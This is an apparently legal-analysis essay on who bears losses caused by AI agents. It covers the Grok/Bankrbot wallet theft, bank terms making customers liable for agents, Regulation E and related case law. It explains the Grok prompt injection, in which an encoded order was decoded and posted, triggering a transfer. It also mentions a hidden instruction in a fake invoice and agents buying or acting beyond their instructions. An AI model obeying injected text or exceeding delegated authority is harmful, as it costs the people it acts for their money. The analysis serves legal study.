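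Bankr has since restored the block in a stronger form. It also pointed account owners to other controls, including a switch that stops Bankrbot from acting on X replies. CryptoSlate describes these controls as already available, while BeInCrypto describes them as newly rolled out. The difference affects xAI's responsibility more than Bankr's, because xAI could not have used the switch if it was introduced after the theft.

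xAI controlled Grok's X account and could decide what Grok would post. It could have stopped Grok from tagging payment services, or checked decoded text before publishing it. But no public evidence shows that anyone at xAI asked for the wallet, gave Grok authority to spend from it or understood that another company treated Grok's posts as payment orders. If 0xDeployer is right that nobody at xAI administered the wallet, this is an extreme example of a gap between permission and authority. Grok had the technical permission to send a fortune and no delegated authority to send anything.

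The wallet was public, as John notes, and carried Grok's name. It is plausible that somebody at xAI had heard of it, but that wouldn't mean they knew how it received commands. Grok posted afterwards that "AI agents and onchain tools still need tighter safeguards". A court should give that post no more weight as an admission by xAI than the PocketOS agent's apology deserved.

The attacker knew that nobody with a right to the tokens had agreed to send them. The evidence is that he encoded the order, sold the tokens at once and disappeared. He could not reasonably have believed that Grok had authority to send them, so the transfer binds no one and he owes back whatever he kept. Recent amendments to the Uniform Commercial Code, which many American states have adopted, generally protect later buyers who pay for such tokens without knowing of anyone else's claim.

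### Theft through an innocent instrument

None of the reports mentions an arrest or a charge, and much about any prosecution would depend on the attacker's country. English and American law show the main difficulties.

It is no defence that Grok and Bankrbot performed every step. Criminal law has long treated a person who acts through an *innocent agent* as the one who committed the crime. In *R v Manley*, an English case from 1844, a man got a nine-year-old to take money from the child's father. The child was too young to be guilty, so the law treated the man as the thief. US federal law similarly punishes anyone who "willfully causes" an act that would be a crime if they did it themselves. A prosecutor may not need the doctrine here, because software is not a person and can be seen as a tool the thief used, like a burglar's crowbar.

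Fraud fits less well. It normally requires a lie, and English courts long doubted that anyone could deceive a machine, since a machine has no beliefs. The Fraud Act 2006 dealt with that by covering false representations submitted to a system "with or without human intervention". But the attacker's message was a request to decode some text and pass it on, not a statement of fact. The prosecution would have to argue that the attacker, by arranging for the order to appear under Grok's name, falsely implied that the wallet's owner wanted the payment. That argument is reasonable, but the defence would contest it.

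Theft avoids the problem because a thief need not deceive anyone. In *R v Hands* (1887), men used a brass disc the size of a penny to get a cigarette out of a vending machine. The court upheld their convictions for larceny, the old name for theft, without asking whether the machine had been deceived. Grok's attacker had no claim to the tokens on any view, but a prosecutor would have to show that they belonged to someone else, which is slightly awkward when the named holder is a chatbot. English law treats property as belonging to anyone who has control of it, and according to Bankr, whoever controlled Grok's X account controlled the tokens.

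Liability under computer misuse laws depends on whether the attacker had permission to do what he did. The American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read the second part narrowly. A police sergeant had taken money to search a licence-plate database, and the Court held that he did not exceed his access, because he was entitled to use the database, even though he used it for a bad purpose. The attacker would argue that everyone may post to Grok. The prosecution would answer that he had no access to the wallet for any purpose and used Grok to get past the check that kept other people out. The prosecution's argument seems better, but it stretches a statute that Congress wrote with passwords in mind.

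English law is clearer. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager sent about five million emails to his former employer's server. His lawyers argued that the owner of a server set up to receive email consents to receiving it. The court accepted that the owner impliedly consents to ordinary messages, but held that this consent does not extend to messages sent to disrupt the system. By the same reasoning, a company that invites the public to send puzzles to its chatbot does not consent to puzzles designed to steal from a wallet.

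### "The system allowed it"

People who exploit cryptocurrency software often argue that "code is law", meaning that whatever the program permits is allowed. Avraham Eisenberg tried this defence in an American criminal court, and it worked better than most lawyers expected.

In October 2022, Eisenberg took about $110 million from Mango Markets, an exchange run by automatic software that let users borrow against their holdings. He traded with himself to drive up the price of Mango's own token, MNGO, which inflated the value of his holdings. The software then let him borrow against that value, and he withdrew the money. He called this a "successful and legal trading strategy".

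In 2024 a jury disagreed and, after a ten-day trial, found Eisenberg guilty of commodities fraud, commodities market manipulation and wire fraud. The Justice Department called it its first case of manipulation on an open cryptocurrency market. In May 2025 the trial judge, Arun Subramanian, vacated the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought those charges in the wrong district. He also acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud for lack of evidence that Eisenberg had lied.

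The judge's reasoning on wire fraud would most interest Grok's attacker. Mango had no terms of service and did not require users to promise repayment. "There was just the word 'borrow,'" the judge wrote, as quoted in DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*. Eisenberg also had not misstated the value of his collateral, because the software measured it itself and got the current market price right.

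Prosecutors appealed and filed their brief on 22 December 2025. They argue that "borrow" means taking something one intends to repay, and that Mango's user guide required interest and a minimum level of collateral. They also argue that it doesn't matter that software made the loans, because banks use programs to approve loans too, and lying to get one is still fraud. They add that humans controlled Mango's software and could pause it, as they did once they saw what Eisenberg was doing. No decision had been reported by early December 2026.

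Even as it stands, the acquittal does not go as far as the slogan. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) observes that a platform's code can shape what its users expect of one another, and so help show whether conduct on it was deceptive. But the judge did not accept Mango's code as an excuse for Eisenberg's alleged manipulation of MNGO's price on other platforms. He assessed that conduct by its effect on the wider market.

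Grok's attacker has a weaker case than Eisenberg on almost every point. Eisenberg used his own accounts and pledged his own holdings, however inflated, while the attacker spent from a wallet that was never his. Mango's software calculated a true market price, whereas the attacker caused Bankrbot to act on the false premise that the person entitled to the tokens wanted to send them. The attack also started on X, where Bankr's code sets no rules. If the appeal court upholds Eisenberg's acquittal, that would help a defendant accused of lying to a program but do little for one accused of theft or computer misuse, since the jury in his trial considered neither.

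Like the attacker in the Grok case, Eisenberg refunded only part of the money, returning about $67 million under a settlement with Mango's members. Blockworks reported that Mango later sued, claiming that it had agreed under duress, and that Eisenberg's lawyers pointed to its three-month delay in complaining. Returning most of the money does not undo a theft, though it may shorten a sentence and does reduce the damages. Whether the attacker in the Grok case may keep the last fifth would depend on who agreed to it, whether that person had any right to give the tokens away, and whether they agreed out of fear of losing everything.

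### Whether the crime excuses the configurers

Suppose the wallet's owner sues Bankr for negligence. Bankr would argue that it was also a victim of the crime, and that the crime is a superseding cause. Older cases often accepted that argument, on the view that people are entitled to expect others to obey the law. Modern American courts instead ask whether the crime was one of the risks that made the defendant's conduct careless. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, if the likelihood of a third person's act is what makes the defendant negligent, that act does not relieve the defendant of liability, even if it is criminal.

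California's cases on stolen vehicles show when an owner who makes theft easy is liable for the thief's driving. In *Richards v. Stanley* (1954), a car owner left the key in the ignition, and a thief drove off and injured a motorcyclist. The state's Supreme Court held that the owner had no duty to protect the motorcyclist from a thief's bad driving. Ten years later, in *Hergenrether v. East*, workers left a two-ton truck unlocked overnight, with the key inside, in a rough part of town. The court upheld the owner's liability because a heavy truck was more dangerous in unskilled hands and the neighbourhood made theft much more likely.

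Bankr's wallet was highly exposed to attack. Anyone could send text to Grok for free, and a successful attack paid immediately. Security agencies had also described the risk. In December 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which warned that developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection. It called language models "inherently confusable" deputies and advised developers to limit what a system can do once someone has fooled it. *How Grok got prompt-injected* (Rivera Campos, 2026) classifies the theft under both prompt injection and excessive agency, which means giving a model more power than its task needs. Both risks were already on the 2025 list published by OWASP, a nonprofit that catalogues software security flaws. OWASP's examples of injection include hiding an instruction in an encoding.

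Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report published with the model in February 2026, also gives success rates for injection attacks in several settings. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time without extra safeguards. Attackers allowed 200 attempts succeeded 78.6 percent of the time without the safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. In a restricted coding environment, no attempts succeeded. The setting therefore mattered as much as the model, and repeated attempts helped attackers in less restricted settings. A company that gave a chatbot access to money three months later could not reasonably assume that it would resist every attacker.

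These rates come from a different company's model, and in one respect they understate Bankr's problem. They measure how often an attacker makes a model do something it should refuse. Grok had no obvious reason to refuse to decode a message, so a model with a perfect score on such tests might have posted the same reply. Bankr's risk depended on how often a stranger could get Grok to post a sentence of the stranger's choosing, and anyone who has used a chatbot knows that this nearly always works.

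Bankr's old block on Grok's replies is still the best evidence, because it shows what Bankr itself foresaw and not just what a careful company should have foreseen. Like Railway's dashboard delay, it existed before the harm, so Rule 407 does not exclude it. The causal link is also short, because this reply would not have triggered a transfer if Bankrbot had ignored Grok's replies. The attacker might have found another way in, but Bankr will struggle to prove that, having removed a block that worked.

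The crime therefore should not free Bankr of liability. Bankr would have a stronger argument that it owed no duty of care, since American courts are wary of negligence claims for financial loss, though creating the wallet automatically weakens that argument. If Bankr opened the wallet without anyone at xAI agreeing to terms, it may have no contractual cap on damages.

xAI has a stronger defence, and it hardly needs the idea of a superseding cause. A company is not usually careless for letting its chatbot translate things. Unless the owner could show that xAI knew its posts could move money, a court would probably find that xAI owed no duty to guard the wallet. Evidence that somebody had warned xAI, or that it had used the wallet itself, would change that quickly.

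### Dividing the missing fifth

If the tokens were worth $200,000 and the attacker kept a fifth, the loss is $40,000. In a hypothetical case where the tokens' owner was blameless, a court could find both companies negligent and assign 70 percent of the fault to the attacker, 25 percent to Bankr and 5 percent to xAI. These invented percentages reflect the attacker's intent, Bankr's loss of a safeguard it had once thought necessary, and xAI's distance from the wallet.

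Under *several liability*, each party owes only its own share, which is $28,000 for the attacker, $10,000 for Bankr and $2,000 for xAI. Under *joint liability*, the owner can demand the whole $40,000 from any of them, and whoever pays can then try to recover the others' shares. The two rules divide the loss the same way if everyone can pay, but not if the attacker has vanished or spent the money.

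| Who bears the $40,000 if the attacker pays nothing | Several liability | Joint liability, Bankr pays and recovers xAI's share | Joint liability, attacker's share redistributed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Owner | $28,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Bankr | $10,000 | $38,000 | $33,333 |
| xAI | $2,000 | $2,000 | $6,667 |

The last column applies a rule, used in some states, that divides a missing party's share among the remaining parties in proportion to their fault. Bankr's 25 percent is five times xAI's 5 percent, so Bankr pays five sixths of the attacker's $28,000 share.

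In the second column, a party with a quarter of the fault pays 95 percent of the loss, which Bankr would call unfair. But under several liability, oddly, the worse a thief's conduct, the larger the thief's share of the fault and the less the careless company pays. Yet companies take precautions like Bankr's block because of people like this attacker. For that reason, the Restatement's volume on apportionment makes an exception to several liability. Someone who negligently fails to protect another person from the specific risk of an intentional wrong must answer for the wrongdoer's share as well as their own. Under that rule, Bankr would owe up to $38,000, and xAI would owe only $2,000 if it had no duty to protect the wallet.

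Local law can make the exception unnecessary. A 1986 ballot measure in California made liability several for pain, suffering and similar harm but left it joint for financial losses, the only kind in this theft.

The assumption of a blameless owner may be wrong. If xAI owned the tokens, its own 5 percent would normally be deducted from its claim, leaving at most $38,000 to recover. If nobody can show clear title, the $40,000 may never have a claimant. Other DRB holders were also hurt if the attacker's sale pushed the price down, but a court would probably treat their loss as purely financial and too remote to recover.

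### Tracing fault with "Operational Agency"

The fault shares above rest on judgment. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose a more disciplined way for courts to divide fault. They worry that when several AI systems act in sequence, each human can escape blame by pointing to the software's independence, a result they call an "accountability chasm".

Their answer is a legal fiction for use as evidence after harm has occurred. The AI system gets no rights or duties. A court examines three of its observable features in place of what the law usually looks for in a person: goal-directedness for intent, predictive processing for foresight, and safety architecture for the standard of care. The court then places the systems and the people on a causal graph and uses it to apportion blame among developers, deployers and users.

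Mukherjee and Chang compare this to older fictions, including one from Roman law. A slave could not be sued, but could trade with a fund called a *peculium*, provided by the master. If the slave's dealings went wrong, creditors could sue the master up to the value of the fund, or for the full amount if the master had ordered the transaction. Grok's wallet looks a little like a *peculium*, but the master's liability depended on having allowed the slave to manage the fund, and Bankr set up the wallet, not xAI.

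A graph of the theft would show two paths to the wallet. One runs from the attacker to Grok, from Grok's reply to Bankrbot, and from Bankrbot to the wallet. The other runs directly to the wallet from whoever supplied the membership token. The graph would help a court examine who could have stopped the theft at each step. Bankr was involved in the last step of both paths and xAI in neither, which supports assigning Bankr the larger share of responsibility.

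The three proxies are less evenly useful here. Examining the safety architecture would lead a court directly to the dropped block and the missing limits on recipients and amounts, though a negligence lawyer would have asked for that evidence anyway. Goal-directedness could mislead a court, because Bankrbot pursued the transfer efficiently from start to finish. The court might take this as a sign of its makers' intent, when the goal came from the attacker. The graph can correct this error, but only if the court records where each goal originated as well as which program pursued it. Predictive processing adds little because people at Bankr had already foreseen the danger.

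The proposal is more useful when there is no attacker. Mukherjee and Chang imagine a user who asks an AI system for a report on market trends. The system creates smaller agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material that the user never mentioned. Nobody intended the copying. A court would need to know whether the developer had trained the system to gather data regardless of the consequences, whether the system had predicted in its plan that it would copy protected works, and whether anyone had installed a check. The answers about how the software behaved could show that a developer who denies all knowledge of the copying had built a product that predictably infringes.

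Even then, a system's goals and predictions may not show what a person intended or knew. A system can pursue a goal that its developer tried to train out of it, and it can record a prediction of harm that no human reads. The proxies are most useful as a reason to look for ordinary evidence of what the people knew, such as test results, design documents and warnings from staff.

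## The American banks that made customers answer for their agents

Bankr and xAI seem to have had no contract over Grok's wallet, so a court would have to divide the loss by fault. A bank can set terms with its customers in advance. In October and November 2026, several of the largest American banks restricted outside AI agents, then changed their customer agreements so that an agent's use of a customer's login counts as the customer's own act. A 1978 federal law limits those clauses because it sets how much a consumer can lose to an unauthorised electronic transfer, and banks cannot contract out of it.

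### From restrictions to new terms

Banks had been worrying about this for a year. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments*, which grew out of a symposium the trade group held in the fall of 2025, has a chapter on what existing law covers and where it has gaps. In January 2026, Lande (2026), writing for the law firm Dickinson Bradshaw, warned that AI tools could "dramatically increase bank liability".

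On 14 October, Bank of America told CNBC that it was limiting agents' access to consumer deposits while it worked out who is liable for a payment that an AI authorises (Albu, 2026, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*). It wanted a human to approve money leaving an account. JPMorgan said on its quarterly results call that it would block agents from client accounts. Citi said it did not let outside agents log in or make transactions, though customers could still give some services read-only access. By 19 October, four of the biggest banks had the same rule that an outside agent could look at an account but could not move money on its own, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026).

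Three days later, people familiar with the matter told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that major banks had detected "unauthorized" agents inside customer accounts. In most of these cases the customer had given the agent permission and a password, but the bank had not agreed. In others, agents had contacted call centres or seemed to act without instructions from anyone. Morgan Stanley, which had begun blocking agents according to the same sources, denied having seen any "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". The report is good evidence that bank executives were alarmed, but it gives no figures for incidents or losses and little evidence that agents were doing much damage.

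Citi changed its online terms in the third week of November, and PNC and Citizens also revised theirs, according to 송 (2026) in the Korean news report *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*. Wells Fargo's new terms took effect on 24 November. Colliander (2026) notes in *Bankerna*, a Swedish report published on 23 November, that the banks were tightening their terms while building their own AI assistants.

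Within two weeks, regulators were reportedly examining the banks' liability policies, according to PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026), published on 7 December. PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported a day later that California was looking at whether major banks were unfairly shifting losses from AI agents to customers.

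### What the customers agreed to

Citi's customer agreement (2026) defines an AI agent as software that takes "autonomous, semi-autonomous, or non-autonomous action" for a customer, which is broad enough to include a script that pays the gas bill. The agreement cautions customers against using agents from outside companies. If they use one anyway, Citi will treat "any access and actions taken by the agent as authorized by You", including payments the agent made because it misread its instructions or exceeded the authority the customer gave it. The customer must monitor the agent, and Citi accepts no obligation to investigate whether the agent had authority.

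Citi takes the same position on stolen passwords. If the login details a customer gave an agent are later "shared, leaked, or otherwise distributed to other persons or AI agents", Citi will treat anything those people or agents do as authorised too. A thief who steals the password from the agent's maker would therefore count as acting with the customer's permission.

The sentence on agents' errors makes an exception for applicable law, but the one on leaks does not. The omission gives Citi no extra rights, because a contract cannot override a federal consumer statute by failing to mention it. But a customer who reads the clause after a theft might think it pointless to make a claim. California could challenge the clause on that ground under its Unfair Competition Law, which covers misleading business practices as well as unlawful ones, though a national bank would probably reply that federal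 banking law overrides the state law.

Citi exempts AI tools that it provides itself. The rest of the agreement still applies to customers who use them, and in it Citi accepts liability if it fails to complete a transfer in the correct amount. A customer whose money was misdirected through Citi's own assistant could at least rely on that clause, but the exemption itself doesn't commit Citi to paying for the assistant's mistakes.

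The same November update also changed the bank's terms for sending money. Under Citibank's *Agreement for Online Funds Transfers* (2026), an agent's instructions bind the customer "even if they exceed or otherwise conflict with any prompts" the customer gave it.

Wells Fargo took much the same approach in softer language. *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), its summary for customers, explains that requests from an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". Customers accepted this by continuing to use online banking. Judging by the passages in Faisal's *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (2026), the agreement itself is blunter and warns that using any agent is "AT YOUR OWN RISK".

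Wells Fargo already treated human helpers this way. Its *Online Access Agreement* (May 2026) made customers responsible for all the actions of a delegate, such as a relative or bookkeeper, "including those you did not want or intend". But the delegate had a separate username and password, and the customer could use the bank's tools to limit what the delegate could do, or end the arrangement by telling the bank. Customers who give an agent their own password are also held responsible for what it does, without any of these controls. The agent can do whatever the customer can, and the bank may be unable to tell which of them is logged in.

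### What federal law counts as unauthorised

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, whose detailed rules are in Regulation E, protects people who hold accounts for personal, family or household purposes. It covers debit cards and most electronic transfers but generally not wire transfers.

A transfer is *unauthorised* if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit from it. The exception is a transfer made by someone to whom the consumer *furnished* an access device, meaning a card, code or other way into the account. Wells Fargo's own definition includes a username and password. The official commentary on the regulation gives the example of a family member or co-worker who exceeds the authority given. If you lend your nephew your card to withdraw $40 and he takes $400, you bear the whole loss, unless you had already told the bank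 that he was no longer allowed to use it. The exception does not cover someone who gets the card by robbery or fraud.

How much a consumer can lose to unauthorised transfers depends on how quickly they report the problem. Suppose a woman learns on Monday that a thief has her password. The thief took $2,000 that morning and will take $3,000 more on Friday. If she tells the bank by Wednesday, within two business days, she loses at most $50. If she waits until Saturday, and the bank shows that an earlier warning would have stopped Friday's theft, she can lose up to $500 and the bank bears the other $4,500. She also has to report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days after the bank sends the statement showing it. If she misses that deadline, there is no cap on what she can lose to later thefts that a report would have prevented.

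The commentary expressly states that a consumer's carelessness does not raise these limits, even if she writes her PIN on the card. In court, the bank must prove that a disputed transfer was authorised. When a consumer reports an error, the bank must investigate, usually within ten business days, or within 45 days if it provisionally returns the money. Citi cannot avoid that duty by disclaiming any obligation to look into an agent's authority.

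The Act also voids any agreement that waives a consumer's rights under it, and under the commentary no agreement can raise a consumer's liability for an unauthorised transfer above the limits. But these rules protect only the rights that the Act confers, so if an agent's payment counts as authorised under Regulation E, Citi's clause does not remove any of them.

### The same $5,000 lost in three ways

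Suppose the owner of the furniture workshop has a personal account at Citi and gives an agent the password so it can pay household bills. She owes a roofer $5,000.

In one version, the agent mistakenly pays a firm with a similar name. The rule on mistaken payments from the Revlon case would entitle the customer to get the money back, but the firm has closed. In another, a criminal sends a fake roofing invoice containing a hidden instruction, and the agent pays the criminal. In the last, the agent does nothing wrong, but a thief steals passwords from the agent's provider, logs in to the customer's account and transfers $5,000.

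| Cause of the loss | What she bears under Regulation E | What she bears under Citi's terms |
|---|---|---|
| The agent errs | Probably $5,000 | $5,000, unless the law provides otherwise |
| A criminal manipulates the agent | $5,000 or about $50, depending on who "initiated" the transfer | $5,000, unless the law provides otherwise |
| Her password leaks from the provider | At most $50 if she reports promptly | $5,000 on paper |

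The password leak is the easiest of these cases to decide. The thief is a person who had no authority and got the password from the provider, not from the customer. Even if she was careless to have furnished it to the provider, carelessness does not increase her liability. Citi's clause would raise her loss from $50 to $5,000, which the Act forbids. I see no good argument for enforcing the clause for consumer transfers under Regulation E, and Citi would do better to rewrite it.

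The case of an agent's error is nearly as clear, and it favours the bank. If the agent is a tool, the owner initiated the transfer herself. If the provider initiated it by running the agent on its own computers, she had furnished the provider with her password, so the provider is in the same position as the nephew. Either way, Regulation E gives her no refund, and Citi's clause mostly restates the law. She could still claim against the provider, subject to any limits in its contract.

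### Whether the agent or its provider is a "person"

Manipulation is the hard case, and the answer depends on how Regulation E defines "person". The definition covers human beings and organisations. Software is neither, so a customer cannot "furnish" a password to the agent in the sense that triggers the exception. Citi makes the same distinction when it refers to "other persons or AI agents", though a bank's wording does not determine what a federal rule means.

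If the agent runs on the owner's laptop, as OpenClaw can, the only people involved are the owner and the criminal. The owner can argue that the criminal chose the payee and the amount and used her software as an instrument, much as a thief may act through an innocent agent in criminal law. On that view, someone she never gave a password to initiated the transfer without authority, and she should lose about $50.

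The bank would compare the agent's owner to someone who believes a fake invoice and sends the money personally. Regulation E generally does not cover that loss, because the consumer initiated the transfer. The bank would argue that if an agent is only a tool, fooling it is the same as fooling its user. But the person who believes the invoice decides to pay it, while the agent's owner made no decision about this payee. The more completely the criminal dictated the payment, the more natural it is to say that the criminal initiated it.

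Her position is worse if the agent runs on the provider's computers. The provider is an organisation, she gave it the password, and it arguably initiated the payment, even though it was tricked. Similarly, a nephew who falls for a scam while using your card is still someone you gave the card to. The same attack could therefore cost her $50 or $5,000 depending on where the software runs, rather than on how careful she was. Congress wrote the statute decades before anyone had to draw this distinction. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and perhaps lead to lawsuits.

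### Credit cards, business accounts and Europe

The legal test changes if the agent pays by credit card. Under Regulation Z, use of a card is unauthorised only if whoever used it had no "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder got no benefit. It therefore matters whether the merchant could reasonably believe the agent had authority, which is not part of the test under Regulation E.

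*Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* (1991) shows how this can hurt a cardholder. Towers gave a fuel card to the chief pilot of a company that managed its jet, and the pilot used it to buy about $89,000 of fuel for flights unrelated to Towers. The federal appeals court held that Towers had to pay because fuel sellers could reasonably think that someone holding the card was allowed to buy fuel with it. An AI agent with a stored card number looks much the same to an online shop as the pilot did to the fuel sellers. But if a thief steals the number from the agent's provider, the thief has no such authority, and the cardholder is liable for at most $50.

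Business bank accounts have less protection. If the thief empties the furniture workshop's account instead of its owner's, Regulation E does not apply. Wires and most other electronic payments that a business sends are usually covered by Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code. It lets a bank treat an unauthorised order as the customer's if the two had agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank followed it in good faith. Citibank has its customers acknowledge that its procedure is "commercially reasonable". The workshop could still recover its $5,000 by proving that the thief did not get the password from a source the workshop controlled, but it is unsettled whether the agent's provider counts as such a source. The same rules generally apply to a consumer's domestic wire, so the thief's choice of payment method can decide who bears the loss.

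Under the European Union's Payment Services Directive of 2015, a bank must normally refund a payment made without the payer's consent, and the customer bears at most €50 in the ordinary case. But a grossly negligent customer can bear the whole loss, whereas carelessness does not increase a customer's liability under Regulation E. A licensed payment company can start payments from a customer's account with the customer's explicit consent, and the bank cannot refuse it access without a valid reason. If that company is responsible for an unauthorised payment, the bank refunds the customer first and the company compensates the bank. The rules for licensed companies do not cover an unlicensed agent that logs in with the customer's password, and a bank might well call handing over the password gross negligence.

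### The banks' reasons and their deposits

The banks' best argument is that they cannot see how an agent got access or what it was told to do. One executive told Mills that the bank struggles to tell whether a customer authorised an agent or the agent got into the account some other way. A bank that receives the right password has little reason to doubt the instruction, and it never sees the prompt the customer typed into someone else's software. It also did not choose the agent and may have advised against using it. Bank of America added that customers might be unable to trace funds an agent had moved.

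Banks also have a reason to dislike agents that work perfectly. According to Albu, American lenders have told regulators that agents could move idle deposits, which are a cheap source of funds for banks, into products that pay more. A customer with $20,000 in an account that pays almost nothing could earn $800 a year at 4 percent. Many people never bother to move the money, but an agent would do it for them.

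This motive does not make the security concerns false, but it is a reason to check how well the restrictions fit them. A transfer to a savings account in the customer's own name at another bank carries less risk of theft than a payment to a stranger. A bank worried mainly about theft could let agents make the first kind of transfer after checking who owns the receiving account, and block or delay the second, while a bank worried about losing deposits would object to both. The blanket bans of October cover both, though this may only be because the banks were in a hurry. If the bans still cover both after the banks have had time to build something better, that will be stronger evidence that the banks are protecting deposits.

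### Who could prevent the loss most cheaply

Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that a loss should generally fall on the *cheapest cost avoider*, the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost. The Hand formula tests whether one party skipped a precaution worth taking, while Calabresi's approach compares the parties. His approach can put a loss on someone who was not careless, to give them a reason to look for better precautions.

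Suppose 100,000 of a bank's customers use agents, and each year 200 of them lose $5,000 apiece, for a total of $1 million. The costs below are also invented.

| Precaution | Yearly cost | Losses avoided |
|---|---:|---:|
| Customers check every payment their agents make | $2,000,000 | $500,000 |
| Providers limit whom an agent can pay and how much | $300,000 | $600,000 |
| The bank confirms new payees, for agents only | $200,000 | $700,000 |
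| The bank confirms new payees, for all its customers | $3,000,000 | $700,000 |

If the bank can recognise an agent, it can avoid the losses at the lowest cost. Otherwise it has to slow down everybody's payments, and the provider becomes the better choice to bear the losses. The banks' complaint that they cannot tell agents from people is therefore their strongest point under this test too. They could partly fix this by giving agents a separate login with its own limits, as Wells Fargo did for human delegates, but they have less reason to do so if their terms put the whole loss on customers.

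On these figures, taking precautions isn't worthwhile for customers, because each would spend $20 of time to guard against an average loss of $10. The banks would reply that the table leaves out the simplest precaution, which is not to use an agent. But a customer who gains $50 a year from an agent in saved time and better interest would be giving that up to avoid an average loss of $10.

Customers should arguably still bear part of the loss. Only the customer knows what the instruction was meant to achieve, and someone who never bears a loss has little reason to avoid a shoddy agent. If the bank refunded everything, it would also spread the cost over all its customers, including those who don't use agents. Leaving the customer with a modest share of the loss, like the $50 in Regulation E, addresses much of these concerns.

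Calabresi and Douglas Melamed suggested in 1972 that when it is unclear who can avoid a loss most cheaply, the loss should fall on the party best able to bargain with the others. By that test it should fall on the bank, which can refuse access to an agent's provider until the provider accepts strict limits and agrees to pay for its leaks. Citi's clauses instead put the loss on the customer, who has the least bargaining power because someone with one account can only accept the provider's standard terms.

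### An issuer that pays and a proposal to charge providers

American Express, by contrast, offered in 2026 to cover some of the errors that AI agents make when buying things with its cards. This suggests that at least one large payment company thinks it can price the risk. A card company has some advantages over a bank that holds deposits. It can dispute a charge with the merchant, whereas money sent by bank transfer may already be gone. American Express also both issues cards and runs the network that connects them to shops.

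A card company also has a different interest from a bank, because it earns a fee when an agent buys something, whereas a bank may lose a deposit when an agent moves money. That difference probably influenced which of them offered to pay. The offer is voluntary and covers only some errors, so customers in general cannot rely on it. Still, it weakens the claim that no financial company could reasonably accept the risk of an agent's mistake.

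The division of duties in *Delegation Rights* would make the agent's provider pay for most of the losses. The provider would pay the $5,000 if the roofing agent acted outside its scope, and it would also pay for the leak, because it controlled how it stored the passwords. Citi might say that its caution against agents is a required warning, which would make account holders responsible for overriding it. But the caution is a general one in an agreement that few people read, not an on-screen message about a particular payment, and a customer who keeps using online banking after an update has not knowingly overridden it.

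The proposal fits the cheapest-cost principle better than Citi's terms do, but a small provider may not have the money to pay a customer's valid claim. Under the European rule for licensed payment firms, the bank refunds the customer and then has to collect from the provider. A similar rule would protect the customer and give banks a strong reason to check a provider's insurance before giving its agents access.

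### A customer's permission and a platform's refusal

Banks also want to keep agents out of accounts altogether, even when customers have invited them. Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company, are in a dispute over whether a company can shut out an agent that its customer has authorized. Perplexity makes a browser called Comet with an assistant that can log in to a user's Amazon account and shop. Amazon told Perplexity to stop and sued it in November 2025, alleging that the assistant disguised itself as an ordinary browser. Perplexity replied that the assistant acts for the user and should have the user's permissions.

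In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, of the federal court in San Francisco, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction. She found strong evidence that Comet entered users' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's, which probably broke federal and California computer misuse laws. The Ninth Circuit put the injunction on hold later that month. Neither order settled the case.

The judge had a close precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power Ventures ran a site that gathered people's social media accounts in one place, and it accessed Facebook with its users' consent. The Ninth Circuit held that it broke the law by continuing after Facebook told it in writing to stop. The court compared this to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and arrives at the bank carrying a shotgun. The bank may throw that person out, and the friend's permission to open the box does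 not entitle them to return.

That reasoning suits a real bank well, since the customer owns the money and the bank owns the computers. A bank that wanted to rely on it should write to the agent's provider, as Facebook did, because a caution addressed to customers gives the provider no notice. The objection to this reasoning is that it lets a platform exclude a useful tool for bad reasons. Amazon has its own shopping assistant and sells advertising shown to people who browse its site, much as banks have their own assistants and deposits to protect. Computer misuse law is a poor way to separate good reasons from bad ones, because it depends mostly on whether the owner refused access.

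Even if Amazon won completely, that would not settle who bears a customer's loss. Under Regulation E, that depends on whether the consumer authorised the transfer, regardless of whether the bank had refused to admit the agent. If a thief steals the workshop owner's password from a provider that Citi had banned, Citi may have a good claim against the provider for entering its systems, but it must still reimburse her for any loss above $50.

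## Google's payment protocol and the AI AGENT Act: proving what was delegated

The banks' strongest complaint was that they never see what a customer told an agent to do. Many of the rules on who pays depend on what the customer authorised, and after a bad purchase she may have no record of it that the bank or the shop will accept. Google has published a technical standard for creating such records, and a bill in the US Senate would require consumer agents to keep some of them.

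### Accurate records that do not settle the dispute

*Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) gives the example of someone who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The retailer can show an order from the customer's account, the agent's provider can show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service can show the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the instruction.

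The gap comes from how people usually give software access to their accounts. The customer approves a connection once, and the provider's software can then present an access token to the shop for weeks. The token shows that the agent may use the account. If the customer later tells the agent not to buy anything, that instruction stays on the provider's computers, so the shop sees the agent's technical permission but not its delegated authority.

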